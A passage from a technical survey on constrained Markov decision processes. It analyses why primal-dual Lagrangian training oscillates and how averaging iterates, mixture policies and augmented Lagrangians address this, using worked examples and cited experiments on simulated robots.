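H' = (λ − 1)(x − 0.3) + (x − 0.3)(1 − λ) = 0.

So H stays constant throughout training. It has a single minimum, at the saddle point x = 0.3 and λ = 1, and grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1 or as λ moves far from 1. The curves of constant H are therefore closed loops around the saddle point, and training follows one of them forever.

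H minus its minimum of about 0.611 equals half the squared error of the multiplier plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the optimal one, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This sum measures how far training is from the solution, and it never decreases.

In a run that starts at x = 0.5 and λ = 1, each loop takes x down to 0.14 and back, while λ moves between 0.59 and 1.41. Near the saddle point, the equations are approximately u' = −0.21v and v' = u, where u = x − 0.3 and v = λ − 1. Their solutions oscillate with period 2π/√0.21, or about 13.7 units of time, and wider loops take longer.

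λ returns to its starting value after a full loop, so its total change, the integral of x − 0.3, is zero. The time average of x is therefore exactly 0.3, and the same argument applied to θ shows that λ averages 1. The average is optimal even though the policy never settles at the optimum.

The floor at λ = 0 limits how wide the loops can get. Without it, λ would later go negative in a run that starts at λ = 0 and x = 0.5. Instead, λ stays at 0 until x has climbed back to 0.3, and training then follows the loop that just touches λ = 0. That loop is still wide, with x ranging from about 0.03 to 0.77 and λ from 0 to 2.

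### When ties remove the damping

Larger CMDPs do have some friction, and it is possible to say where it comes from. For one budget, generalize H to half the squared distance of λ from λ* plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy from an optimal one, averaged over the states in proportion to the time that the optimal policy spends there. Under natural policy gradient with very small steps, and with both updates running at the same rate, this quantity changes at the rate

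−[L(π*,λ*) − L(π,λ*)] − [L(π*,λ) − L(π*,λ*)].

The two saddle-point inequalities make both brackets nonnegative, so the distance never grows. When λ* is positive, π* uses exactly the budget, so the second bracket is zero. Any decrease in the distance then comes from the first bracket, which is the gap between the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ* and its value for the current policy.

If the maximizer at λ* is unique, the damping continues until the policy reaches it. If other policies tie with the optimal one at λ*, the damping disappears once training reaches any of them, even if that policy is infeasible. In the running example every policy ties, so there is no damping. The same ties that prevent λ* from determining the policy therefore also keep training from settling.

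### Finite steps spiral outwards

A computer takes steps of finite size, and this makes matters worse. If both variables take a step of size η at the same time, the errors near the saddle point follow

u ← u − 0.21ηv and v ← v + ηu.

The matrix of this update has eigenvalues 1 ± iη√0.21. Their imaginary part makes the errors rotate, and the errors grow at each step by a factor equal to their magnitude, √(1 + 0.21η²). This factor exceeds 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps slow the growth but cannot reverse it. With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 137 updates and widens the oscillation by about 15%. With η = 0.01, a turn takes ten times as many updates and widens it by about 1.5%. Giving the two variables different step sizes α and η replaces η² with αη in the growth factor, so the errors still grow.

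Every update also increases H far from the saddle point, until the multiplier reaches its floor at zero. H is a convex function of θ and λ, so its level curves enclose convex regions. Each update moves along the tangent to the current level curve, and that tangent lies outside the enclosed region, where H is larger.

Near the saddle point, updating the policy first and then using the new policy to update the multiplier stops the oscillation from growing but doesn't shrink it, because the product of the eigenvalues is then exactly 1. Reducing the step sizes over time can also stop the growth, but if both shrink together, the iterates still have no tendency to move toward the saddle point.

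The same instability occurs outside reinforcement learning. The Lagrangian of a CMDP is linear in the occupancy measure and linear in the multiplier, so the problem is a bilinear game. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that optimization researchers have long known about the instability, and points to work by Guojun Zhang and Yaoliang Yu on the problems with gradient methods in such games.

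### Which variable should move faster

The loops change shape if the multiplier moves R times as fast as the policy instead of at the same speed. Near the saddle point, the swing in the policy x is √(0.21/R) times the swing in the multiplier λ. With R = 100, x swings by only 0.046 for each unit by which λ swings, but with R = 1/100 it swings by 4.6. A designer who wants to limit swings in the policy should therefore prefer a fast multiplier.

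Szepesvári reached this conclusion in his blog post with a noiseless simulation that has one state and two actions. The goal is to minimize x, the probability of one of the actions, while keeping it at 1/2 or above. The solution is x = 1/2, with the multiplier λ = 1. In one run, x takes steps of size 1/k at update k and λ takes larger steps of size 1/√k. The other run swaps the step sizes. In each run, only the variable with the smaller steps converged. When that was λ, the policy kept swinging between its extremes.

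With a fast multiplier, a slowly changing policy should improve its reward against a multiplier that has already adjusted to it. If the policy violates the constraint, the multiplier has time to rise until the penalty is large, and the policy reverses direction before it has gone far. With a slow multiplier, the policy has time to maximize the penalized reward at each λ, so training behaves like dual descent and has the same jumps.

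Yet most of the literature on learning in CMDPs updates the multiplier on the slow time scale. Szepesvári traces this to Vivek Borkar's 2005 paper on finite CMDPs. Shalabh Bhatnagar and K. Lakshmanan extended this approach to function approximation in 2012, with weaker guarantees, and Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor extended it to more general constraints and neural networks in 2019. Szepesvári suspects that convenience is one reason. A slow multiplier simplifies the analysis and lets the designer reuse any algorithm for ordinary MDPs, whereas a slow policy requires an algorithm that moves in small, gradient-like steps.

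Borkar uses the envelope theorem, a relative of Danskin's theorem that can handle kinks, to show that the slow multiplier converges to its optimal value. The multiplier also converges in the simulation. The dispute is over a remark after one of Borkar's theorems. Szepesvári objects that the remark suggests the policy converges to the optimum too, which the method cannot guarantee.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) cites Borkar for the claim that training at a fixed λ* is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. That holds if only one policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. When a CMDP's optimal policy has to randomize, updating the multiplier slowly yields λ* and the optimal value, but the policy keeps switching.

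Szepesvári's argument for his alternative is also incomplete. It relies on a version of Danskin's theorem whose conditions the CMDP Lagrangian does not meet, because the best multiplier against an infeasible policy is infinite. He writes that he has not seen a complete analysis and lists a proof as an open question. The usual theory also requires the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, and steps of 1/√k do not meet this condition. This is harmless without noise, and he recommends a slightly faster decay when there is noise.

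The method is also slow. With Szepesvári's step sizes, R equals √k, so after a million updates the multiplier moves only 1,000 times as fast as the policy, and the swing in x is still about 3% of the swing in λ. He calls the oscillations and slow convergence in his successful run worrying, given how simple the example is.

### Oscillation in small experiments

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran a primal-dual method on the monitoring problem, updating the policy with gradient steps instead of maximizing exactly. They used 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each. The step size was 0.025 for the policy and 0.0025 for the multipliers, following the usual practice of updating the multipliers more slowly. The policy kept switching between extremes that each violate a constraint, although the constraints held on average over the run.

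The switches also came late. The multiplier for R1 passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy in R1 did not change until about rollout 390,000. For those 8,000 rollouts, or 80,000 steps, the agent followed a policy that was no longer optimal for the current multipliers. With exact maximizers, the policy had switched immediately. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that the primal-dual method has to relearn the maximizing policy after each crossing. The multiplier keeps growing in the meantime, so the temporary violation is larger than under exact maximization.

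In the running example, the factor x(1 − x) can cause such a delay. When x is close to 0 or 1, the factor is close to zero, so the policy barely changes even if the multiplier is far from 1. After a long time learning to choose "slow", an agent has strongly negative log-odds of choosing "fast", and these have to rise back toward zero before it often chooses "fast" again. Ordinary policy gradient is slower still because its update contains the square of this factor.

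*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly tests natural policy gradient on a problem almost identical to the running example. The problem has one state and two actions. The first action earns reward, and the second earns credit towards a constraint of at least 0.7. The optimal policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the Lagrangian is the same as in the running example. Over 1,000 iterations of the primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues, both the reward and the constraint violation kept oscillating. The rewards were deterministic, so random payoffs cannot be the cause.

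The step sizes in that experiment were 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) for the policy and 2/√1000 (about 0.063) for the multiplier. The policy's step size was about 22 times as large, which by the calculation above should produce wide swings in the policy. A different ratio might have reduced the swings but would not have removed them without some form of damping.

The same method also oscillates in a problem with more states. In an earlier experiment, Lu and colleagues tested it on a constrained cliff world, a grid of 21 states and four actions in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. The agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, but it earns credit toward the constraint for every step that ends neither at the goal nor in the chasm. The final policy again depended on when training stopped. Both plots come from papers that propose a rival method and contrast it with this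 one, so they are better evidence that oscillation occurs than of how severe it is after careful tuning.

### What noise and function approximation add

An algorithm can compute costs exactly in these small problems, but a robot has to estimate them from a limited number of episodes, and the errors feed into the multiplier. If the agent in the running example estimates its cost from ten random choices per update, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.145 near x = 0.3. The errors are as often positive as negative, but each one adds to the multiplier's squared error on average, and without friction nothing removes what has been added.

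With η = 0.1 and simultaneous updates, noise and finite steps together move a run away from the saddle point, even if it starts exactly there. After about 460 updates, the run's expected H is as high as on the loop where x swings between 0.14 and 0.5. Using more episodes per update reduces the noise but requires more data.

Delays can also make the oscillations grow. If the multiplier is updated using the cost of an older policy, it keeps rising for a while after the current policy is back within budget, so each swing is larger than the last. Function approximation makes such delays likely. The widely used actor-critic method trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate the values of the current policy, and uses these estimates to improve the policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that how useful a critic is depends on the policy settling down, which in some CMDPs it never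 does. The critic's estimates then always lag behind the changing policy.

The designer can try to manage these problems by tuning, but must trade reward against constraint satisfaction. OmniSafe warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and that small ones can lead to violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes primal-dual methods as simple but identifies oscillation as a serious problem, and adds that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate its constraints.

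One remedy is PID control, which sets the multiplier using the current violation, accumulated past violations and how quickly the cost is changing. The standard update uses only accumulated past violations, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) argue in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this causes oscillation, overshoot and constraint violations during training. They report that the extra terms improved results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. But these terms also need tuning. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a paper on a later benchmark of this kind, the multiplier oscillates if it reacts too strongly to the current cost and becomes sensitive to noise if it reacts too strongly to changes in the cost.

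In large problems, though, the policies that training switches between may all have costs close to the budget, so whether oscillation matters for neural networks is an empirical question.

### Fixed and adapted multipliers in deep reinforcement learning

The study by Spoor and colleagues is the most extensive of the experiments considered here, covering eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a simulated robot moves around a plane while avoiding certain areas or objects, and in the other four, a walking or hopping robot should move forward as fast as possible without exceeding a velocity limit. The policy learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

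For each task, Spoor and colleagues first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the reward attainable at each cost. For each of two cost limits, they then compared the best of these multipliers with the standard gradient update and a PID update. They trained each setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

The table counts, from their results, the tasks in which the average cost of the ten runs exceeded the limit.

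| Tasks and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four navigation tasks, limit 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Four navigation tasks, limit 25 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Four velocity tasks, limit 25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Four velocity tasks, limit 400 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All 16 settings | 7 | 4 | 7 |

No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the cost limit even within a task. The gradient update came closest to staying within the limits. Its four violations were small, and the largest was a cost of 27.75 against a limit of 25. With the fixed multiplier, the average cost was often far above or below the limit. It was 4.75 on one navigation task with a limit of 25, and 506 on the task with the four-legged "Ant" robot, where the limit was 400.

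We would expect these misses if cost changes steeply with the multiplier near λ*, as it does at a kink. On the HalfCheetah task with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds, so some runs must have ended far above the limit and others far below the average. But the misses could also have other causes. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of them to smoothing in the curves from which they chose the multipliers, and neural network training can vary a great deal between seeds for reasons unrelated to constraints.

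The PID results of Spoor and colleagues look worse than those of Stooke and colleagues, but the two studies used different controller settings. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration and set the term for changes in cost to zero, which removed the component meant to anticipate overshoot. Their controller also accumulated past violations with a factor of 0.0001, compared with 0.035 for the gradient update. A multiplier that rose too slowly could explain their worst result, an average cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10 on a navigation task. Spoor and colleagues call for tests of other settings.

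The study explains why the gradient update can oscillate and violate the constraint during training. Its results are less informative about oscillation than its size suggests, because its table reports averages over the last 5% of training. Each run consisted of 1,750 rounds of collecting data and updating the policy, so these averages cover about 88 successive rounds. A policy that swung from well above the limit to well below it every 20 rounds could appear in the table as meeting the limit.

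Such an average doesn't describe a policy that anyone would use. As Lu and colleagues observe, practitioners usually deploy the final policy, whose cost depends on where in the cycle training stopped. Variation across seeds adds to the risk of violating the limit. Spoor and colleagues note that a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that violate it, and they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

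## Averaging the iterates

A designer can use the average over training rounds by storing each round's policy. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one stored policy at random and follows it throughout. This is called a mixture policy, and its expected reward and cost are the averages of the stored policies' expected rewards and costs. In the running example, drawing "fast" 30% of the time and "slow" otherwise solves the CMDP. The multiplier updates produce roughly these proportions automatically.

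### Why the average cost approaches the budget

The update sets λ_{k+1} to λ_k + η(V_c(π_k) − d), or to zero if that number is negative. Either way, λ_{k+1} is at least λ_k + η(V_c(π_k) − d), so

V_c(π_k) − d ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η.

Now add this up over rounds 0 to K − 1 and divide by K. Every multiplier except the first and the last cancels, which leaves

(1/K) Σ_k V_c(π_k) − d ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK).

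This telescoping bound holds for any sequence of policies. The average violation can stay large only if the multiplier grows in proportion to K.

In dual descent, Slater's condition prevents such growth. Let π̄ be a policy that stays under budget by ξ. Since π_k maximizes the Lagrangian at λ_k,

V_r(π_k) + λ_k(d − V_c(π_k)) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ_k ξ.

If π_k exceeds the budget, the second term on the left is at most zero, so λ_k is at most (V_r(π_k) − V_r(π̄))/ξ. Let R be the largest difference in reward between two policies and B the largest distance between a policy's cost and the budget. The multiplier then rises only when it is at most R/ξ, and each step raises it by at most ηB. A multiplier that starts at zero therefore never exceeds R/ξ + ηB.

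In the running example, R/ξ is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, but the multiplier never exceeds 1.07. After 1,000 rounds with η = 0.1 and λ_0 = 0, the multiplier is 1.00 and the bound is 1/(0.1 × 1000) = 0.01. The agent has chosen "fast" in 310 rounds and "slow" in 690, so the mixture costs 0.31. This exceeds the budget by exactly the bound, because no update had to be clipped at zero.

Nearly all of this excess comes from the first 15 rounds, before the multiplier passed 1. Of the remaining 985 policies, 295 are "fast", so a mixture of only those 985 has a cost of just under 0.3.

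### The matching bound on reward

A mixture could meet the budget by being too cautious, so the reward needs its own bound. The maximum of the Lagrangian is never below the constrained optimum V_r*, which gives

V_r(π_k) ≥ V_r* + λ_k(V_c(π_k) − d).

A policy therefore earns less than V_r* only if it is under budget while the multiplier is positive. To see how much these shortfalls add up to, square the update:

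λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k(V_c(π_k) − d) + η²B².

The middle term contains the product that appears in the reward bound. Solving for it, summing over the rounds and dropping the nonnegative term in λ_K² gives

(1/K) Σ_k V_r(π_k) ≥ V_r* − λ_0²/(2ηK) − ηB²/2.

With λ_0 = 0, the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2. That is 0.0245 in the running example, where B = 0.7. (The actual mixture earns 0.31, slightly more than the optimum, because it is slightly over budget.)

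A smaller step size η lowers the bound on lost reward but raises the bound on the violation after the same number of rounds. Choosing η in proportion to 1/√K makes both bounds shrink like 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. Starting with a larger λ_0 also reduces the violation, but it increases the term λ_0²/(2ηK) in the bound on lost reward.

### From subgradient methods to policy gradients

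Optimization researchers encountered the same problem outside reinforcement learning when they used prices to split large planning problems into smaller ones. Larsson, Patriksson and Strömberg (1999), in *Ergodic, primal convergence in dual subgradient schemes for convex programming*, note that linear programmers called it the noncoordinability phenomenon, meaning that prices alone cannot coordinate the smaller problems.

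Larsson and colleagues prove that the averages approach the set of optimal solutions in any convex problem that satisfies Slater's condition. This extends earlier results by Naum Shor and others for linear programs. The step sizes must shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Each solution is weighted in proportion to its step size, though equal weights also work if the steps shrink roughly like 1/k. The proof contains the telescoping bound, with the sum of the step sizes in place of ηK.

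They also recommend starting the average late, because early solutions tend to be poor. In *Primal convergence from dual subgradient methods for convex optimization*, Gustavsson instead gives later solutions more weight and reports that this clearly outperformed previous weighting rules on problems of routing several goods through a network.

These guarantees concern the limit, but a designer can run only finitely many iterations. Nedić and Ozdaglar, in *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (2007), fix the step size and bound the constraint violation and the objective after any number of iterations, as in the derivation above. Slater's condition again keeps the multipliers bounded, which is enough to prove these bounds. With shrinking steps, the proof needs more than bounded multipliers. Anstreicher and Wolsey, in *Two "well-known" properties of subgradient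 optimization*, point out that for linear programs, the correctness of the averages depends on the multipliers converging.

In practice, few agents maximize the Lagrangian exactly in each round. If every policy comes within ρ of the maximum, the bound on reward worsens by ρ. A primal-dual method that takes one small policy step per round doesn't guarantee this, because its policy can be far from the maximum at the current multiplier. *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2020) gives a result that covers this case.

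In each state, the policy update multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential of its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. The advantage is measured on a combined reward, which includes the constraint term weighted by the multiplier. In online learning, this rule is called multiplicative weights. Its average result comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, even when the rewards change from round to round. Here the rewards change because the multiplier does, and the fixed choice is the optimal policy π*. The policies' average combined reward is therefore not much worse than that of π*, although individual policies can do much worse.

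Ding and colleagues also cap the multiplier, so the telescoping bound fails whenever the cap limits an increase. They instead bound the violation using the concavity of P(b), the best reward attainable with budget b. Concavity implies that a mixture exceeding the budget by v earns at most λ*v more than V_r*. Suppose the mixture's reward shortfall relative to V_r* plus C times its violation is at most δ, for a constant C ≥ 2λ*. Then (C − λ*)v ≤ δ, so v ≤ 2δ/C.

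Their bounds apply to values without the factor (1 − γ) and to rewards and costs between 0 and 1. After T iterations, the average reward is within

4/((1 − γ)²√T)

of the optimum, and the average violation is at most

(1/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T).

The bound does not depend on the numbers of states and actions, but its constants are large. In the running example, where γ = 0 and ξ = 0.3, guaranteeing an average violation of 0.01 takes about 205,000 iterations. With γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 in reward takes 1.6 billion iterations. These are worst-case figures, but dual descent reached a violation of 0.01 in the running example after 1,000 rounds.

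The bounds assume a table with a separate parameter for each state-action pair. For other differentiable policies, such as neural networks, Ding and colleagues prove that the loss of reward still shrinks like 1/√T, but the violation shrinks only like 1/T^(1/4). Both retain an error that depends on how well the policy class can follow the ideal update. Halving the shrinking part of the violation takes 16 times as many iterations. The concavity argument does not apply here, because strong duality can fail when a network can represent only some policies.

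Mixing policies does, however, close the duality gap. Suppose the agent in the running example could only represent "always fast" and "always slow". The best feasible policy would then earn 0, while the lowest value of the dual function would still be 0.3. A mixture of the two policies earns 0.3, which closes the gap. In general, allowing mixtures makes the set of attainable costs and rewards convex, whatever policies the network can represent.

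The same reasoning applies to supervised learning. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) train models under constraints such as fairness and robustness. They prove that a model drawn uniformly from all training rounds nearly meets every constraint on average. For the last model alone, they can guarantee only that its Lagrangian is close to the optimal value, though their experiments suggest that using the last model is usually not a serious problem in typical learning tasks.

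### Four kinds of average

All of these theorems concern averages of rewards and costs. A designer who reads that "the average policy" is near-optimal could build at least four different things:

| What the designer averages | Are reward and cost the averages of the stored policies' values? | What it takes to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policies, by drawing one per episode (mixture policy) | Yes | All stored policies |
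| Occupancy measures | Yes, for discounted values | How often each policy visits each state |
| Action probabilities in each state | Not in general | All stored policies |
| Network weights | Not in general | One running average |

Averaging occupancy measures, as in the proof of strong duality, gives one stationary policy with the same expected discounted reward and cost as the mixture. In the running example, averaging over the 1,000 rounds of dual descent gives a policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.31 at every step.

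Averaging the action probabilities directly, instead of the occupancy measures, can give the wrong policy when a problem has more than one state. The running example doesn't illustrate this because it has only one state, so both methods give the same policy.

Suppose instead that an agent first decides whether to enter a room and, if it enters, acts either safely or riskily inside. Acting riskily has a cost of 1, and every other action has a cost of 0. Policy A always enters and acts safely. Policy B never enters, but would act riskily if it were inside. Both have an expected cost of 0, and so does any mixture of them. But averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that enters with probability 1/2 and, once inside, acts riskily with probability 1/2. Its expected cost is 0.25, so it violates any budget below that.

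The average combines A's tendency to enter the room with B's behaviour inside it, even though B never enters. Policies like B can easily arise in training. While the multiplier is high, an agent may learn to avoid the room altogether, and it then gets no more experience that would correct its behaviour inside.

Weighting by visits repairs the average. If ρ_k(s) is the share of time that policy k spends in state s, the policy recovered from the averaged occupancy measures is

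π̄(a|s) = Σ_k ρ_k(s) π_k(a|s) / Σ_k ρ_k(s).

Both policies reach the door equally often, so π̄ enters with probability 1/2. Only A ever enters, so B's choices inside get no weight. π̄ therefore always acts safely and has zero cost.

In a large problem, the designer does not know ρ_k(s) for every state, but can run the mixture, record the states and actions, and train a network to predict the action from the state, weighting later steps less according to the discount factor. A perfect predictor would be exactly π̄, because each policy contributes few actions to the data at states it rarely visits. In practice, the network makes errors that can lead the agent into states the data barely cover, so the mixture's guarantee does not carry over without a bound on the prediction error.

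Network weights are the most convenient thing to average because a running average needs only as much memory as a second copy of the network. But averaging them can give the wrong policy even with a single state. Suppose the policy has one weight, the log-odds of "fast", and that training alternates between x = 0.99 in 30% of rounds and x = 0.01 in the rest. The mixture has an expected cost of 0.304. The two log-odds are about 4.6 and −4.6, so their weighted average is −1.84, which corresponds to x = 0.14. This policy is feasible but gives up more than half of the reward. If the budget were 0.7 and the proportions were reversed, averaging the weight would give x = 0.86 and exceed the budget by 0.16.

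Averaging weights can also fail because two networks with hidden layers can compute the same policy with their hidden units in a different order. The average of their weights can then compute something unrelated. Ding and colleagues proved that the feasible set need not be convex in the policy's parameters. A point between two feasible parameter settings can therefore be infeasible, so averaging weights has no general guarantee of feasibility. The errors from averaging weights or action probabilities are small when the networks are very similar, but the swings in training can produce very different policies, and those are the ones a designer would want to average.

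### What a mixture policy costs

A mixture policy avoids these errors, but the designer has to keep every policy in it. Spoor and colleagues ran 1,750 rounds in each training run. At four bytes per weight, storing 1,750 networks of a million weights each takes 7 gigabytes, which is manageable for a small robot controller. Networks of a billion weights each would take 7 terabytes.

The more serious drawback is that the guarantee holds only on average over the random draw, as Lu and colleagues stress. In the running example, about 30% of draws give the "always fast" policy, which exceeds the budget by 0.7. If the designer draws one policy and installs it on a robot, there is a 30% chance that the robot breaks the constraint for as long as it operates.

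Redrawing the policy for each episode brings the average cost closer to the budget over many episodes, but the discounted cost of each episode is still either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46 around its mean of 0.3. A stationary policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.3 at every step has the same expected cost, but with γ = 0.99 its standard deviation is only 0.03. The constraint in a CMDP limits only the expected cost, so it does not distinguish between the two policies. That may be acceptable for an energy budget shared by a large fleet, but not when every run matters.

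A policy drawn from an optimal mixture can behave very differently from what the designer wanted, as in the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The agent starts in R0 and has to spend a third of its time in each of the regions R1 and R2. Under one optimal mixture, the agent either moves back and forth between R0 and R1, with probability 2/3, or goes to R2 and stays there, with probability 1/3. The expected long-run share of time is 1/3 in each of the three places, so the mixture meets both constraints and attains the optimum, but no single run monitors both R1 and R2 over the long term.

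Averaging the occupancy measures does not help in this case, because these are long-run shares and the recovery formula was proved for discounted ones. The policy that stays in R2 spends a long-run share of zero in R0, so the recovered policy always moves from R0 to R1 and never reaches R2. With discounting, the first step counts for something, and the recovered policy has a small chance of moving to R2 on each visit to R0, about 1% when γ = 0.99. It then stays in R2 for good. The expected discounted shares are the same as the mixture's, but this is still an odd way to monitor two regions. (An agent can also alternate between policies within one run, by continuing to update the multiplier while it acts, which is the approach that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues take.)

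Averages can also hide violations that occur during training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish soft violation, in which rounds under budget offset rounds over it, from hard violation, which counts only the excesses. Over the 1,000 rounds of dual descent in the running example, the 310 "fast" rounds exceed the budget by a total of 217 and the 690 "slow" rounds fall short of it by 207. The soft violation is therefore 10 and stays near that level however long training continues, while the hard violation of 217 grows by about 0.21 per round. The difference matters if an excess means a collision with a real robot, because later rounds under budget can't undo it.

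### Reducing the mixture to a few policies

A mixture doesn't need equal weights. Once the designer has estimates of each stored policy's reward and cost, a linear program can choose the probabilities w_k:

maximize Σ_k w_k V_r(π_k) subject to Σ_k w_k V_c(π_k) ≤ d, Σ_k w_k = 1 and w_k ≥ 0.

With m budgets, the linear program has m + 1 constraints besides the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative. A corner solution therefore has at most m + 1 positive probabilities, by the same counting argument that limits how much a CMDP's optimum has to randomize. With one budget, two policies are enough, and the designer can delete the rest. In the running example, the linear program assigns probability 0.3 to "fast" and 0.7 to "slow", which also removes the excess of 0.01 left by equal weights.

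Larsson and colleagues describe this kind of linear program as the master program of Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, a classic method for large linear programs. In that method, solving the master program also gives the new multiplier. With one budget and two policies in the mixture, the new multiplier is the difference between their rewards divided by the difference between their costs. At this value, the two policies tie on reward minus the multiplier times cost. The agent then trains a new policy with this multiplier. If the new policy scores higher than the tied ones, it is added to the linear program; otherwise the mixture is already optimal. Starting from "fast" and "slow", the multiplier is 1 and no policy does better, so the method stops at once.

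If the designer discards the policies that have probability zero after each round, there are never more than m + 2 policies to store. This procedure is the simplex method for linear programs, with reinforcement learning supplying the new candidate policies. It relies on the agent solving the problem well for each set of multipliers, since a poor solution can make it seem that no better policy exists.

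*Multiple-response agents* (2025) applies a related idea to dual methods in general. For each price, every agent returns several nearly optimal responses instead of one. Solving a small optimization problem then gives the combination of responses that comes closest to satisfying the constraints and complementary slackness. In the paper's tests, this method typically reached a feasible, approximately optimal solution within a few tens of iterations.

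A smaller mixture solves the storage problem, but the designer still has to estimate the rewards and costs from a limited number of episodes. With thousands of stored policies, some will have cost estimates that are too low by chance, and the linear program tends to select policies with overly favourable estimates. The designer therefore needs to evaluate the selected policies again on new episodes, and may need to choose the probabilities with a safety margin.

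The mixture also meets the budget only on average over the random draw of policies. In the running example, the optimal mixture has to include "fast", so 30% of episodes exceed the budget by 0.7. The designer could exclude every stored policy that is far over budget, but after dual descent only "slow" would be left. Training with small steps does produce intermediate policies, and in the running example each loop passes through x = 0.3 twice, so the designer could keep the best feasible policy. In a larger problem, however, a policy can meet the budget exactly and still be far from optimal, and training isn't guaranteed to pass close to an optimum.

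Merging the remaining policies into one would remove the need to draw one at random. This is easy if two policies differ in a single state, since the merged policy only has to randomize there. Two trained networks usually differ in many states, and merging them brings back the problem of weighting each policy by how often it visits a state. The alternative is to change the training problem so that its last policy converges.

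## Augmented Lagrangians

At the optimal multiplier λ*, policies that violate the constraint can have the same Lagrangian value as optimal policies. An augmented Lagrangian breaks these ties by subtracting a quadratic penalty that is zero for optimal policies and positive for the other tied policies. Hestenes and Powell proposed this method in 1969 for problems with equality constraints. *Augmented Lagrangians and Applications of the Proximal Point Algorithm in Convex Programming* (Rockafellar, 1976) analyses it for convex problems with inequality constraints.

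### How the penalty breaks the ties

A budget is an inequality, so the penalty should not force an agent to spend money it has no use for. The definition therefore introduces a slack variable z ≥ 0 for the unused part of the budget and penalizes departures from V_c(π) + z = d:

L_β(π,λ) = max_{z ≥ 0} [ V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) + z − d) − (β/2)(V_c(π) + z − d)² ].

Here β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the starting probability β in the earlier two-state example.) The best slack for a given policy is z = max(0, d − V_c(π) − λ/β), and substituting it gives

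L_β(π,λ) = V_r(π) − λe − (β/2)e², where e = max(V_c(π) − d, −λ/β).

So e is the excess over the budget or −λ/β, whichever is larger. Apart from signs, this is Rockafellar's formula, which becomes the ordinary Lagrangian as β goes to zero.

At λ*, the maximizers of L_β are exactly the optimal policies of the CMDP, for every positive β. This follows from the definition and strong duality. For any policy π, V_r(π) − λ*e equals L(π,λ*) − λ*z, which is at most L(π,λ*) and therefore at most the constrained optimum V_r*. Hence

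L_β(π,λ*) ≤ V_r* − (β/2)e².

An optimal policy has e = 0 by complementary slackness, so its augmented Lagrangian equals V_r*. Any other maximizer must also attain this value, which requires e = 0. Its cost then equals d if λ* is positive and is at most d if λ* is zero, so the policy is feasible. Since the augmented Lagrangian equals the reward when e = 0, the policy's reward is V_r*.

In the running example, the augmented Lagrangian is

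x − λ(x − 0.3) − (β/2)(x − 0.3)²

unless x is so far below 0.3 that e reaches its lower limit. The maximizer is x = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/β, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 this gives x = 0.3 and nothing else. Small errors in the multiplier now do little harm. With β = 2, a multiplier of 0.99 leads to x = 0.305, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian leads to x = 1. Small errors in the maximization are also harmless, since at λ = 1 any policy within 0.0001 of the maximum has x within 0.01 of 0.3.

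The penalty also works in the monitoring problem, where the ordinary Lagrangian at λ1 = λ2 = 1 equals 1/3 for every policy. The augmented Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for each region, and both penalties are zero only if the agent spends an expected third of its time in each region. But the mixture policy, under which no single run monitors both regions, is still a maximizer because the penalties apply to expected shares of time.

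### Updating the multiplier

The designer still has to find λ*. The classical procedure, the method of multipliers, maximizes L_β over policies, sets λ to λ + βe, and repeats. Since e is never below −λ/β, the multiplier cannot become negative. In the running example with β = 2 and λ = 0, the first policy has x = 0.8. The update raises λ by 2 × 0.5 to 1, and the next policy is the optimum.

Lu and colleagues use half the step, λ + (β/2)e. Starting again from λ = 0, the multiplier goes through 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and x goes through 0.8, 0.55, 0.425 and 0.3625. Every policy in this run exceeds the budget, but the error halves each round, so the seventh policy is within 0.01 of the optimum. Starting from λ = 1.4 gives x = 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and so on, which approaches the optimum from the feasible side. A designer who cannot accept any excess could start with a high multiplier or train with a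 slightly lower budget.

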